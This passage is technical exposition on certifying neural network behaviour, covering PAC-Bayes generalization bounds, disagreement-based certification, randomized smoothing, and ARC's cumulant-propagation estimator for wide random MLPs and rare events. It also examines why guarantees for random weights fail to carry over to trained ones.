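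The prover chooses two distributions over weights, a prior P and a posterior Q. The prover must fix P before seeing the training data. Q can depend on the data in any way, and is usually a Gaussian centred on or near the trained weights. Despite the names, Q need not come from Bayes' rule. The bound applies to a noisy network that draws new weights from Q each time it classifies an input.

The theorem uses two measures of difference. For error rates q and p,

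kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, and its unit is the nat. It is zero if the distributions are the same and grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely. (The same quantity can measure how strongly training has selected the weights.) In Langford's version of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every Q satisfies

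kl(q̂‖q) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)] / n,

where q̂ is the noisy network's average training error and q is its true error, whenever q is the larger of the two.

The proof shows why the prior P must not depend on the data. Suppose a fixed setting of the weights makes k errors on the n training examples, and let r be 1 divided by the probability that a fresh data set of the same size would produce exactly k errors. When r is averaged over random data sets, each of the n + 1 possible values of k contributes its probability times the inverse of that probability, which is 1, so the average is n + 1. If P does not depend on the data, the average is still n + 1 when the weights are also drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data set, the average of r under P is at most (n + 1)/δ.

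A general inequality extends the result from P to any other distribution Q. The average of ln r under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of r under P. Because large gaps between a network's training error and its true error are exponentially unlikely, ln r is at least n times the kl between the two. Averaging this lower bound over Q gives the theorem.

The proof never assumes that the trained weights were drawn from P. The prior divides up the allowed failure probability, and a poor choice only makes KL(Q‖P) large. Unlike a reference distribution, it doesn't have to describe where the weights came from, which is why Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks.

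It does matter when the prover chooses P. Suppose a network has memorized 60,000 random labels, so it makes no training errors but can only guess on new inputs. If the prover could choose P after training, they could set it equal to Q, making the KL divergence zero. The formula would then give an error rate of about 0.02% for a network that is wrong half the time.

For a more realistic case, take n = 60,000, a training error of 0.03 with noise, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and 95% confidence. The right-hand side of the theorem is

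(5,000 + ln(60,001/0.05)) / 60,000 = 5,014 / 60,000 ≈ 0.0836.

We now need the largest q for which kl(0.03‖q) is at most 0.0836. The kl is 0.080 at q = 0.15 and 0.085 at q = 0.155, so the solution is about 0.154, and the noisy network's error rate is at most about 15%. A simpler version of the bound, q ≤ q̂ + √(0.0836/2), gives 23%.

The confidence level hardly affects this result. It contributes 14 of the 5,014 nats, and lowering the failure probability from 5% to one in a million adds only 11 more. With a KL divergence of zero, the bound would be 3.4%, so almost all of the gap between 3% and 15% comes from letting Q depend on the data. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². More noise therefore reduces the divergence but also causes more training errors, so the prover has to balance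 the two.

### The first useful numbers for neural networks

*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) applied this idea to networks with two hidden units, trained on only 100 or 200 examples. They measured how much noise each weight could take before training accuracy fell by a set amount, then rescaled all the noise together so that the total loss of accuracy was 5% on one task and 1% on the other. Their bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier ones, which were well above 100% and so ruled nothing out. The noise did little harm on new data, typically raising the error rate by about half a percentage point on the second task.

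Testing each weight separately doesn't work for large networks, because most individual weights have almost no effect. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead used gradient descent to minimize the bound over all the weights and noise levels together. They also centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, because training tends to end closer to them than to zero. The theorem allows this choice because the initial weights don't depend on the data.

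Their networks learned to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images.

| Network | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Training error with noise | PAC-Bayes bound | Test error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | Over 100% | 50.3% |

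The bounds are about five or six times the test error, but they were the first informative bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They also depend on what the network has learned. When a network of the same size is trained on random labels, the KL divergence is about 40 times larger, and the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

Adding noise greatly reduces the amount of information the bound has to count, because a weight that can vary widely without affecting the output doesn't need to be specified precisely. The network in the first row has a KL divergence equivalent to about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. The Coq proof had to count almost 16,000 bits, even though its network had fewer than 8,000 weights.

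Later work has improved on these figures, but a test set still gives tighter bounds. Langford found this for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks.

### From noisy weights to the trained network

Most users run a trained network without adding noise to its weights, and the PAC-Bayes theorem doesn't cover that network. The theorem bounds an average over Q, and any single setting of the weights has probability zero under Q, so the average would be the same even if the network at the centre of Q always failed.

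One solution is to also add the noise when using the network. Another is to classify each input by a majority vote among networks drawn from Q. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the networks' average error rate. In the example above, this gives a bound of 31%. Neither approach certifies the original network, and Dziugaite and Roy suggest that doing so may require additional structure.

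Measuring disagreement offers a more general solution. Let f be the trained network and h any other classifier. If f is wrong on an input, then either h is also wrong or the two give different answers. Therefore

error of f ≤ error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certify an unmodified network f by training a "surrogate" h that is easier to certify, then adding a bound on how often h disagrees with f. The exact binomial calculation gives the bound on disagreement from new inputs, which don't need labels.

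The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has a certified error of 14.0%. Adding its disagreement with the trained network gives a bound of 28.1% on the trained network's error, which is 5.8% on test data. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the bound rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the test error is 0.5%. Noise in the surrogate's weights increases both the surrogate's error and the disagreement, so it adds to the bound twice.

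These surrogates also use a different kind of prior from Dziugaite and Roy's. Bazinet and colleagues first train a network on part of the data (60% or 70% for CIFAR-10) and compute the bound using only the rest. This is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The KL divergence is then only 1.6 nats, so the noisy network barely differs from the prior, and the result is close to an ordinary test on held-out data.

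Their tightest bounds come from an even simpler surrogate, which they train on a random subset of the data and test on the rest. This bounds the original network's error at 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10. By comparison, a 5.8% error rate on a labelled test set of 10,000 images would give a bound of about 6.4% at the same 99% confidence. The disagreement method is therefore most useful when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

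It can also compare two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues show that 4-bit versions of two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, have error rates at most about 2 percentage points higher than the originals when classifying product reviews.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtain a tighter bound for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They divide the training data into five parts and train an extra network on each combination of four. For each of these, they also build a simple classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours, as measured in the network's last hidden layer. The bound for the original network adds up three quantities:

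- the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier on the part of the data left out of training
- how often this classifier disagrees with the extra network on the same images
- how often the extra network disagrees with the original one on new, unlabelled images

After an allowance for sampling error in each, the total is 13.0% for a network with 4.7% test error and 12.4% for a larger one with 4.3% test error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best bound is 44.6%, compared with a test error of 19.4%.

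The nearest-neighbour step helps diagnose a weak bound by showing whether it comes from poorly separated classes or from unstable training. The step is not needed to certify the network. The left-out images have labels, so one could test the extra network on them directly and replace the first two quantities with a single smaller one. The approach also avoids the loss of accuracy caused by adding noise to the weights. In one of Göring and colleagues' experiments, a little weight noise reduced a network's accuracy to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same noisy network's last hidden layer still reached 84%.

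Large language models have so many weights that standard bounds on them are often vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) instead certifies the choice of a prompt and leaves the weights fixed. This bound can still be too loose when data are scarce. If the prior treats all sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 as equally likely, choosing one adds a complexity penalty of 216 nats, which is too large for a useful bound from 100 labelled examples. A more informative prior gives sensible prompts a higher probability in advance, so their penalty is smaller.

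### Noise added to the inputs

In randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, the prover generates the Gaussian noise added to each input, so its distribution is known exactly and the independence assumption holds by construction. If the most common answer appears with probability at least p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same answer, the zero-failure calculation gives p = 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ. The certificate covers one image at a time, so it doesn't depend on the distribution of images in use. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

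## Guarantees for networks with randomly drawn weights

Sampling treats a network as a black box and ignores its weights. Someone who knows which distribution the weights came from can sometimes do better with the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues do this for random MLPs with a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that computes the average output from the weights without running the network or assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones. They prove that it beats sampling on average over Gaussian weights if the network is wide enough. The same calculation is badly wrong for some particular weights, which are easy to write down.

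Researchers have long described wide random networks with Gaussian distributions. For a fixed input, each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian weights, so its value is Gaussian over the random draw of the weights. The same holds in later layers if the previous layer is held fixed, and the variance approaches a constant as the width grows. An infinitely wide random network therefore has jointly Gaussian outputs on any set of inputs. Wu and colleagues trace this view to work by Neal in 1996, and later researchers used similar limits to study training. But these results describe variation over random weights, so they don't give the quenched average for a particular network, where the weights are held fixed.

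### One hidden layer

Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. A first-layer unit with weights w receives w·x, which is exactly Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to |w|, the length of w. ReLU removes the negative half, so the unit's average output is

E[ReLU(w·x)] = |w| / √(2π) ≈ 0.399 |w|.

For w = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the average is about 1.99. The formula holds for any weights, including trained weights and those chosen by an adversary. To get the average output of a network with one hidden layer, we multiply these averages by the last weight matrix. This step is also exact, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent. The guarantee therefore assumes only the input distribution.

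### The second layer

A second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. These outputs are not Gaussian, since each is zero half the time. If the sum has many small and nearly unrelated terms, however, the central limit theorem makes it close to Gaussian. For a Gaussian Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

E[ReLU(Y)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ Φ′(μ/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ′ is its derivative, the bell curve.

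Consider a second-layer unit whose only input is the output of one first-layer unit, multiplied by a weight of −1, and let the first-layer unit's weight vector w have length 1. The second-layer unit receives −ReLU(w·x), which is never positive, so its output is exactly 0 for every x. The formula instead gives an average output of 0.086, because it treats −ReLU(w·x) as a Gaussian with the same mean (−0.399) and standard deviation (0.584), and such a Gaussian is positive about a quarter of the time.

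The error depends on how the second-layer unit combines its inputs. In the first three rows below, the first-layer weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the first-layer outputs are independent.

| What the second-layer unit reads | True average output | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, with weight −1 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Two units, with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 | 0.199 | 0.233 |
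| 256 units, half with weight 1/16 and half with −1/16 | 0.2328 | 0.2329 |
| 256 identical units, each with weight −1/256 | 0 | 0.086 |

The Gaussian estimate is almost perfect for the third row, even though the weights there follow a regular pattern. The estimate doesn't need random weights, only sums of many small terms that are close to independent. The last row has 256 small terms, but they all rise and fall together, so their sum is no closer to Gaussian than a single term. If the weights of a wide network are drawn independently from a Gaussian, it is extremely unlikely that a few large terms will dominate a sum or that the terms will be strongly dependent. A process that chooses weights for their behaviour, such as training, could produce either problem.

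### Cumulants and Hermite expansions

To improve on the Gaussian estimate, Wu and colleagues keep track of how far each layer's distribution departs from a Gaussian. They describe the departure with cumulants, written κ. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher orders follow from a rule about averages of products: the average is a sum over all the ways of dividing the factors into groups, with each group contributing its cumulant. For three variables,

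E[ABC] = κ(A)κ(B)κ(C) + κ(A)κ(B,C) + κ(B)κ(A,C) + κ(C)κ(A,B) + κ(A,B,C).

The last term is what remains after accounting for the means and pairwise covariances. If A, B and C are the same variable, it measures how lopsided the distribution is. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian.

A variable's skewness is its third cumulant divided by the cube of its standard deviation. In the counterexample, the second-layer unit's input has a skewness of −1.64. If the unit instead takes input from 256 independent first-layer units with random Gaussian weights, the skewness typically has a magnitude of about 0.025.

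Cumulants pass easily through a weight matrix, because they respond to sums and multiples one variable at a time: κ(2A + 3B, C) = 2κ(A, C) + 3κ(B, C). The nonlinear step is harder. For this, Wu and colleagues write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. If t is a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. Cutting the sum short therefore gives the best approximation of that degree, as measured by mean squared error. For ReLU, the expansion is

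ReLU(t) = 0.399 + 0.5t + 0.199(t² − 1) − 0.017(t⁴ − 6t² + 3) + …

The first number is the average output found above. For a unit with a different mean and variance, the algorithm uses an expansion fitted to a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

Multiplying the kth coefficient by k! (and rescaling for the standard deviation) gives a number cₖ, which determines how much the kth cumulant shifts the average output:

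average output ≈ c₀ + c₃κ₃/6 + c₄κ₄/24 + …

In the counterexample, including the third cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.086 to 0.051, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.041, which is still far from the true value of 0. In a wide random network, κ₃ and κ₄ are small enough that these corrections are tiny, and the later terms are smaller still.

### From the input to the output

The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, has a setting K, which is roughly the highest order of cumulant that it tracks. With K = 2 it works as follows:

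1. Start with the input distribution, which has mean zero, variance 1 for each input and no covariances.
2. At each weight matrix W, replace the list of means μ by Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each activation function, treat every unit's input as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its output. For two different units, multiply the covariance of their inputs by c₁ for each unit.
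4. Repeat for each layer, and return the means after the last matrix.

For ReLU, the calculations in step 3 have closed formulas. With weights of variance 2/n, a first-layer unit's weights have a squared length of about 2, so its output has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The formulas give both values exactly if we use the actual squared length instead of 2. Means first become approximate at the second hidden layer, where the input is no longer exactly Gaussian.

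The rule for covariances in step 3 keeps only the first term of a series. For two ReLU units whose inputs have variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.08ρ² + …

In a first layer with 256 inputs, ρ is typically about 1/16, so the ρ² term is only 2% as large as the first term, and this ratio shrinks as the width grows. The variance of a single unit corresponds to ρ = 1, where the first term gives 0.25 but the true variance is 0.341. Increasing the width does not reduce this error, so step 3 calculates variances separately.

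The same problem affects higher-order cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. Wu and colleagues solve it by also expanding powers of the activation function, such as its square. When K is odd, they also track the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every unit appears in pairs. With K = 1, for example, the algorithm tracks the means and the total variance.

In tests on networks with four hidden layers, the algorithm without these adjustments could no longer compete with sampling, because its mean squared error stayed roughly constant as the width increased. The full algorithm's error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ at large widths, as the theory predicts.

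Tracking higher-order cumulants takes a lot of memory and computation. At width 256 there are about 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates because the order of the units doesn't matter. Passing the Kth-order cumulants through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. For K of 3 or more, a "factorized" version stores them in a compressed form and gets the same answer in about nᴷ operations.

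### The two theorems

The first theorem, Theorem 5.1, covers networks with any fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions, whose weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n. It states that there is an estimator G such that, for each output i,

E[(G(θ, ε)ᵢ − m(θ)ᵢ)²] = O(ε²),

where m(θ) is again the quenched average and the outer average runs over the random weights. The notation O(ε²) means that the left-hand side is at most a constant times ε² as the width n grows. The estimator takes O(n²/ε²) operations, the same as sampling, since sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each.

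Theorem 5.2 uses the factorized version. If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the estimator needs O(n/ε²) operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling.

For some error targets, the factorized algorithm reduces the number of operations by more than the factor of n that the theorem guarantees. With K = 3, the mean squared error is of order 1/n³. Sampling needs about n⁵ operations to match it, and the factorized algorithm needs about n³, a factor of n² fewer. But K must be a whole number, so a target only slightly smaller than 1/n² already requires K = 3, which gives more accuracy than needed. The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because it must cover this worst case.

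Each assumption enters the proof at a particular step.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | At the start, where every cumulant of the input is zero except the variances |
| Independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n | At each weight matrix, to work out how large the next layer's cumulants and errors are on average |
| Large width | When the algorithm drops high-order cumulants, which shrink as powers of 1/n |
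| Fixed depth | In the induction over layers, where each layer can increase the error by a constant factor |
| Polynomial activation functions | At each activation, so that the formula for the new cumulants has finitely many terms |
| ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n | When choosing K, which has to stay below a fixed limit |

A short calculation shows how the proof uses the assumption about weights. Let M be the covariance matrix of one layer's outputs, and let W be the next weight matrix. The covariance between the inputs to units 1 and 2 of the next layer is the sum of W₁ₐ Mₐᵦ W₂ᵦ over all a and b. Squaring this sum and averaging over W produces a great many products of four weights. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, a product contributes only if its weights match up in pairs, and the average of the squared covariance is

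(2/n)² × (the sum of all the squared entries of M).

If M has about the same variance v in each diagonal entry and small off-diagonal entries, this comes to 4v²/n. The covariance is therefore typically about 2v/√n, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

The calculation holds M fixed while averaging over W, so W must be independent of all the earlier layers. This is true when each layer's weights are drawn independently. It is not true of a recurrent network, even one with a random matrix, because the same matrix is applied at every step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects random recurrent networks to be much harder for this reason. The pairing rule also requires Gaussian weights, since other distributions add further terms. Wu and colleagues leave dependent or non-Gaussian weights as an open problem. The exact variance matters less, as long as it shrinks like 1/n.

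The same kind of pairing argument bounds the cumulants of every order. Up to constant factors, a third-order cumulant is typically at most 1/n in size. A fourth-order cumulant can also reach 1/n if its units appear in pairs, but is otherwise typically at most 1/n^1.5. The algorithm treats paired cumulants specially because of this difference. In the counterexample, the weights violate these bounds at the second layer, where the skewness is 1.64 however wide the rest of the network is.

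The method works less well for deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly agree. Sampling error, by contrast, does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling when the depth increases without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error goes to zero.

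The polynomial assumption excludes ReLU, which Wu and colleagues use in most of their experiments. A ReLU has infinitely many terms in its Hermite expansion, so the formula for the new cumulants may not converge. They believe that they could extend the theorems to general activation functions with more work. So far, the evidence that the method works for ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer is experimental.

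### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues ran each of their ReLU networks on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs to find the true averages. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations. By their counts, for a network with four hidden layers of width 256, the analysis with K = 1 takes roughly as many operations as two ordinary runs, the analysis with K = 2 takes as many as several hundred runs, and the factorized version with K = 3 takes as many as on the order of ten thousand runs.

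| Hidden layers | Factorized algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

"1,000 times better" means a mean squared error 1,000 times lower for the same number of operations. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

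The result for eight layers is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee an advantage only when the network is wide enough for its depth. They don't specify how wide that is. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse because the higher-order terms were not yet small. Users have to test whether the method works at a given width and depth.

The algorithm's advantage over sampling is also smaller when measured in running time rather than operations. On Wu and colleagues' graphics processors, it still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that it is often slower overall. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the code performs inefficiently. Wu and colleagues think better code would fix this.

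Results were similar with two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. The tanh networks needed a different weight distribution, with random constants, called biases, added to each unit's input after the first layer. Without biases, flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so every average is exactly zero. Using the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one worked slightly less well than ordinary training.

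In 2026, ARC launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms for random MLPs. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, each entry receives a network's weights and a compute budget and must return the average activations of the hidden layers. The main score is the mean squared error at the final layer. The second phase closed on 19 September 2026, and the final ranking depends on a fresh private run of each team's chosen entry.

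### Rare events in random networks

N random tests usually miss an event whose probability p is far below 1/N. If p is 100 times smaller than 1/N, about 99% of sets of N tests give an estimate of zero, and most of the rest give 1/N, which is 100 times too high. The root mean square error is about 10p, whereas always guessing zero gives an error of p.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU in a network with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks with four hidden layers of width 256 and grouped the results by the size of the true probability. With K = 3, their algorithm used about as much compute as running 5,695 samples.

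With that much compute, sampling was worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, around 2 in a million. It remained the best method down to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

Two of the other methods help explain the result. One uses samples to estimate the mean and variance of the input to the threshold function, then assumes this input is Gaussian. The other also estimates the third cumulant from samples. Including the third cumulant improved the estimates for rare events, and cumulant propagation improved them further by computing the cumulants more accurately than sampling could.

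The third cumulant matters much more in the tails of a distribution than near its centre. A skewness of 0.025 changes the average output of a ReLU unit by at most about 0.001 standard deviations. But a Gaussian exceeds a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above its mean about once in a million draws, and the same skewness changes that probability by roughly 45%.

The theorems don't cover these estimates because the threshold function isn't a polynomial. They also bound the absolute error, so an error of 0.001 would count as small even for a probability of one in a million, which is 1,000 times smaller. The 30% figure is an average over random networks, so the error for any one network could be larger. By comparison, 5,695 tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 5 in 10,000, but that bound would hold with 95% confidence for weights from any source.

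In a random network, the input to the threshold function exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to add up. A network could instead contain a unit that responds strongly to one unusual pattern in the input, and a few cumulants might then give very little information about how often that unit fires. Random weights almost never produce such a unit.

### Random half-spaces

ARC has studied a simpler problem in which the distribution also determines whether a solution is known. Given k unit vectors v₁, …, vₖ in n dimensions, each defining the half-space of points x with vₜ·x ≥ 0, the task is to estimate the probability that a random x lies in all k half-spaces. This is the probability that a layer of k ReLU units with weight vectors −v₁, …, −vₖ outputs only zeros.

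If the vectors are perpendicular, the k conditions are independent and the answer is 2⁻ᵏ, or about 0.001 for ten vectors. If all ten vectors are the same, the answer is 1/2, and if two of them point in opposite directions, it is 0. For two vectors with v₁·v₂ = ρ, the probability is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

For two random vectors in 256 dimensions, ρ typically has a magnitude of about 1/16, which moves the probability from 0.25 to about 0.24 or 0.26. With ten vectors, the 45 pairs together typically shift the answer by roughly a quarter of its value. An accurate estimator therefore has to use the actual vectors, even though they are random.

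The Alignment Research Center solves the problem by building a polynomial one vector at a time. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the constant 1. At step t, it multiplies the current polynomial by hₜ and replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of degree at most d. After the last vector, it returns the exact average of the final polynomial.

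The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples the algorithm must compete with. In 256 dimensions, 65,536 samples give d = 2. Finding the best fit by ordinary regression would take about 1/ε⁴ operations, which is too slow. Writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials reduces this to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

As with random MLPs, the guarantee bounds the mean squared error over a random draw, here of the vectors. It assumes the vectors are isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. Two half-spaces show how the method can fail without this assumption. With d = 2 and a large n, the best fit to the first half-space is about 0.5 + 0.399t, where t is the component of x along v₁, scaled to have variance 1. If v₂ is perpendicular to v₁, multiplying by h₂ and averaging gives the correct answer of 1/4. If v₂ is −v₁,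 the same calculation gives 0.25 − 0.159 ≈ 0.09, but the true probability is 0. Isotropic random vectors in high dimensions are almost never close to opposite, so cases like this hardly affect the average error.

Other distributions can make such cases common. If the vectors vary mostly along a few directions, many pairs will be nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The Center believes it has solved the problem, apart from some details, for Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance aI + bμμᵀ, which vary equally in every direction except along μ. When the Center described the problem in 2025, it had no solution for a general covariance matrix.

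The method extends to other problems with enough symmetry. ARC has used it to estimate the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a matrix with random entries of 1 and −1. ARC has since grouped these problems as expectations of random products. Half-spaces whose vectors come from a learning algorithm were also unsolved in 2025. ARC did not know whether an estimator would need information about how the algorithm had chosen the vectors, or whether the problem is simple enough to solve from the vectors alone.

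## What has to be assumed once the weights have been trained

The theorems of Wu and colleagues for random MLPs bound an average over networks with independent Gaussian weights. Training starts from such weights and changes them until the network behaves in a chosen way. Networks for which an estimate is badly wrong could be rare under the Gaussian distribution but common after training, and the theorems don't rule this out.

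A bound for random weights can still hold after a limited amount of selection, but training selects weights far beyond that limit. A guarantee for trained weights therefore needs a different assumption.

### How much selection a bound can survive

Suppose a failure has probability d under the reference distribution. "Failure" can mean that the network misbehaves or that an estimate for it is badly wrong.

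In the simplest kind of selection, someone draws N networks independently, each of which fails with probability at most d, and keeps one. The network they keep can be a failure only if at least one of the N is, so by the union bound the probability of keeping a failure is at most Nd, even if they deliberately keep the worst.

The same idea works without counting draws. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the distribution of the selected weights. If no setting of the weights is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under Q as under P, then the failing networks as a group are also at most 2ᵏ times as likely, so the selected network fails with probability at most 2ᵏd. For example, a developer might draw random networks until one passes a test that a random network passes with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Networks that pass are then exactly 2ᵏ times as likely under Q as under P.

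The KL divergence D = KL(Q‖P) limits only the average logarithm of this ratio. Let q be the probability of failure under Q. Sorting all networks into two groups, those that fail and those that don't, cannot increase the divergence, so kl(q‖d) ≤ D, with the same kl as in the PAC-Bayes theorem. In kl(q‖d), the terms other than q ln(1/d) add up to at least −ln 2, so

q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/d).

| What is known about the selection | Bound on the failure probability | Result if d is one in a million |
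|---|---|---|
| Someone kept one of N = 1,000 networks | Nd | 0.001 |
| The density ratio is at most 2ᵏ, with k = 20 | 2ᵏd | 1.05, so no bound is left |
| The KL divergence is D = 5 nats | (D + ln 2) / ln(1/d) | 0.41 |

The failure probability can really be as high as about 0.41, because a process that moves 41% of the probability onto failing networks, and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities unchanged, has a divergence of almost exactly 5 nats. In other cases the KL bound is far too high. For example, keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 networks gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats. The formula then allows a failure probability of 0.48, but counting the draws limits it to 0.001.

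Training selects much more strongly than this. If a random network's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions were independent guesses, it would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so requiring a perfect score already means k = 100. In Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes calculation, a small digit classifier had a divergence of 5,144 nats from a Gaussian around its initial weights. With that divergence, the formula gives a 1% bound only if d is below about 10⁻²²³⁰⁰⁰, whereas Markov's inequality, applied to a mean squared error, gives values of d such as 1% or 0.01%.

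These formulas allow for selection that favours failures as much as possible. Real training may not do this. If the choice of weights is independent of the failure, the probability stays at d, and training for low loss could make some failures rarer. But each of these is a further claim about training that needs its own support.

### Treating the training run as the random draw

One alternative is to use the distribution of trained networks as the reference distribution. The random draw is then the seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Training no longer counts as selection, because it helps produce the reference distribution. The inequalities above apply only to choices made after training. A developer who trains 20 networks and releases one of them has to multiply d by 20.

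Finding d is difficult because no one has a formula for the distribution of trained weights. The usual way to learn about that distribution is to train many networks. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of seeds lead to a failure takes about 300 training runs with no failures. If all 151 transformers that Gross and colleagues trained had passed some test, that would show, with the same confidence, only that fewer than 2% of seeds fail it. Training a large language model even twice is expensive, and any change to the data or the learning rate creates a new distribution.

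### Theorems about very wide networks

Researchers can also try to prove what training does to random weights. The best-known results concern the limit of infinite width. Wu and colleagues point to the Neural Tangent Kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 to describe training in this limit. As the width n grows, each weight needs to move less to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

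A short calculation shows why small movements are enough. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 hidden units, each multiplied by +1/100 or −1/100. Training can raise the output by 1 by changing each unit's value by only 0.01, in the direction that its sign calls for:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If the changes had random directions, their combined effect would typically be about 0.01. Training makes their effects add up, so the combined effect is 100 times larger.

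Weights that stay close to their starting point can still be very atypical. If training fits every label exactly, the trained weights satisfy a set of equations that random Gaussian weights satisfy with probability zero. The density ratio is then infinite, however little each weight has moved. A bound on the average output at initialization doesn't carry over to the trained network either, because training is meant to change the output. The theory instead gives a formula in which the trained network equals the initial network plus a correction for each training example, and one can average these terms separately. The guarantee then depends on the training data as well as on the initial weights.

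The infinite-width limit holds the depth, the data set and the training time fixed, and it requires independent random initial weights, a particular scaling of the output and small training steps. Versions for finite networks generally need a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples. Even if the width grew only as the square, a training set of 60,000 images would require 3.6 billion units per layer. The hidden units also barely change in this limit, so the theory doesn't cover networks that learn new features, such as Gross and colleagues' transformers, which learned an attention pattern that favours larger numbers.

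Mean-field theory uses a different scaling, in which the output is an average over hidden units instead of a sum with weights of size 1/√n. Each unit can then change a great deal during training, but the units affect one another only through the average. In a very wide network, each one therefore evolves almost like an independent draw from a common distribution, which shifts during training. The reference distribution is no longer the Gaussian at initialization, and a prover has to work out the new one.

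Near-independence is useful only if the remaining correlations are small enough. For the 1,000 small errors discussed earlier, a correlation of 0.1 made the standard deviation of the total ten times larger than under independence. A correlation of 1/n, here 0.001, makes it only about 40% larger. Mean-field theory gives correlations of roughly this size, but the basic theorems cover a single hidden layer, and their error bounds typically grow exponentially with training time. A bound on pairwise correlations is also of little use for very rare events, which can depend on many units acting together.

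### A structured part and a random remainder

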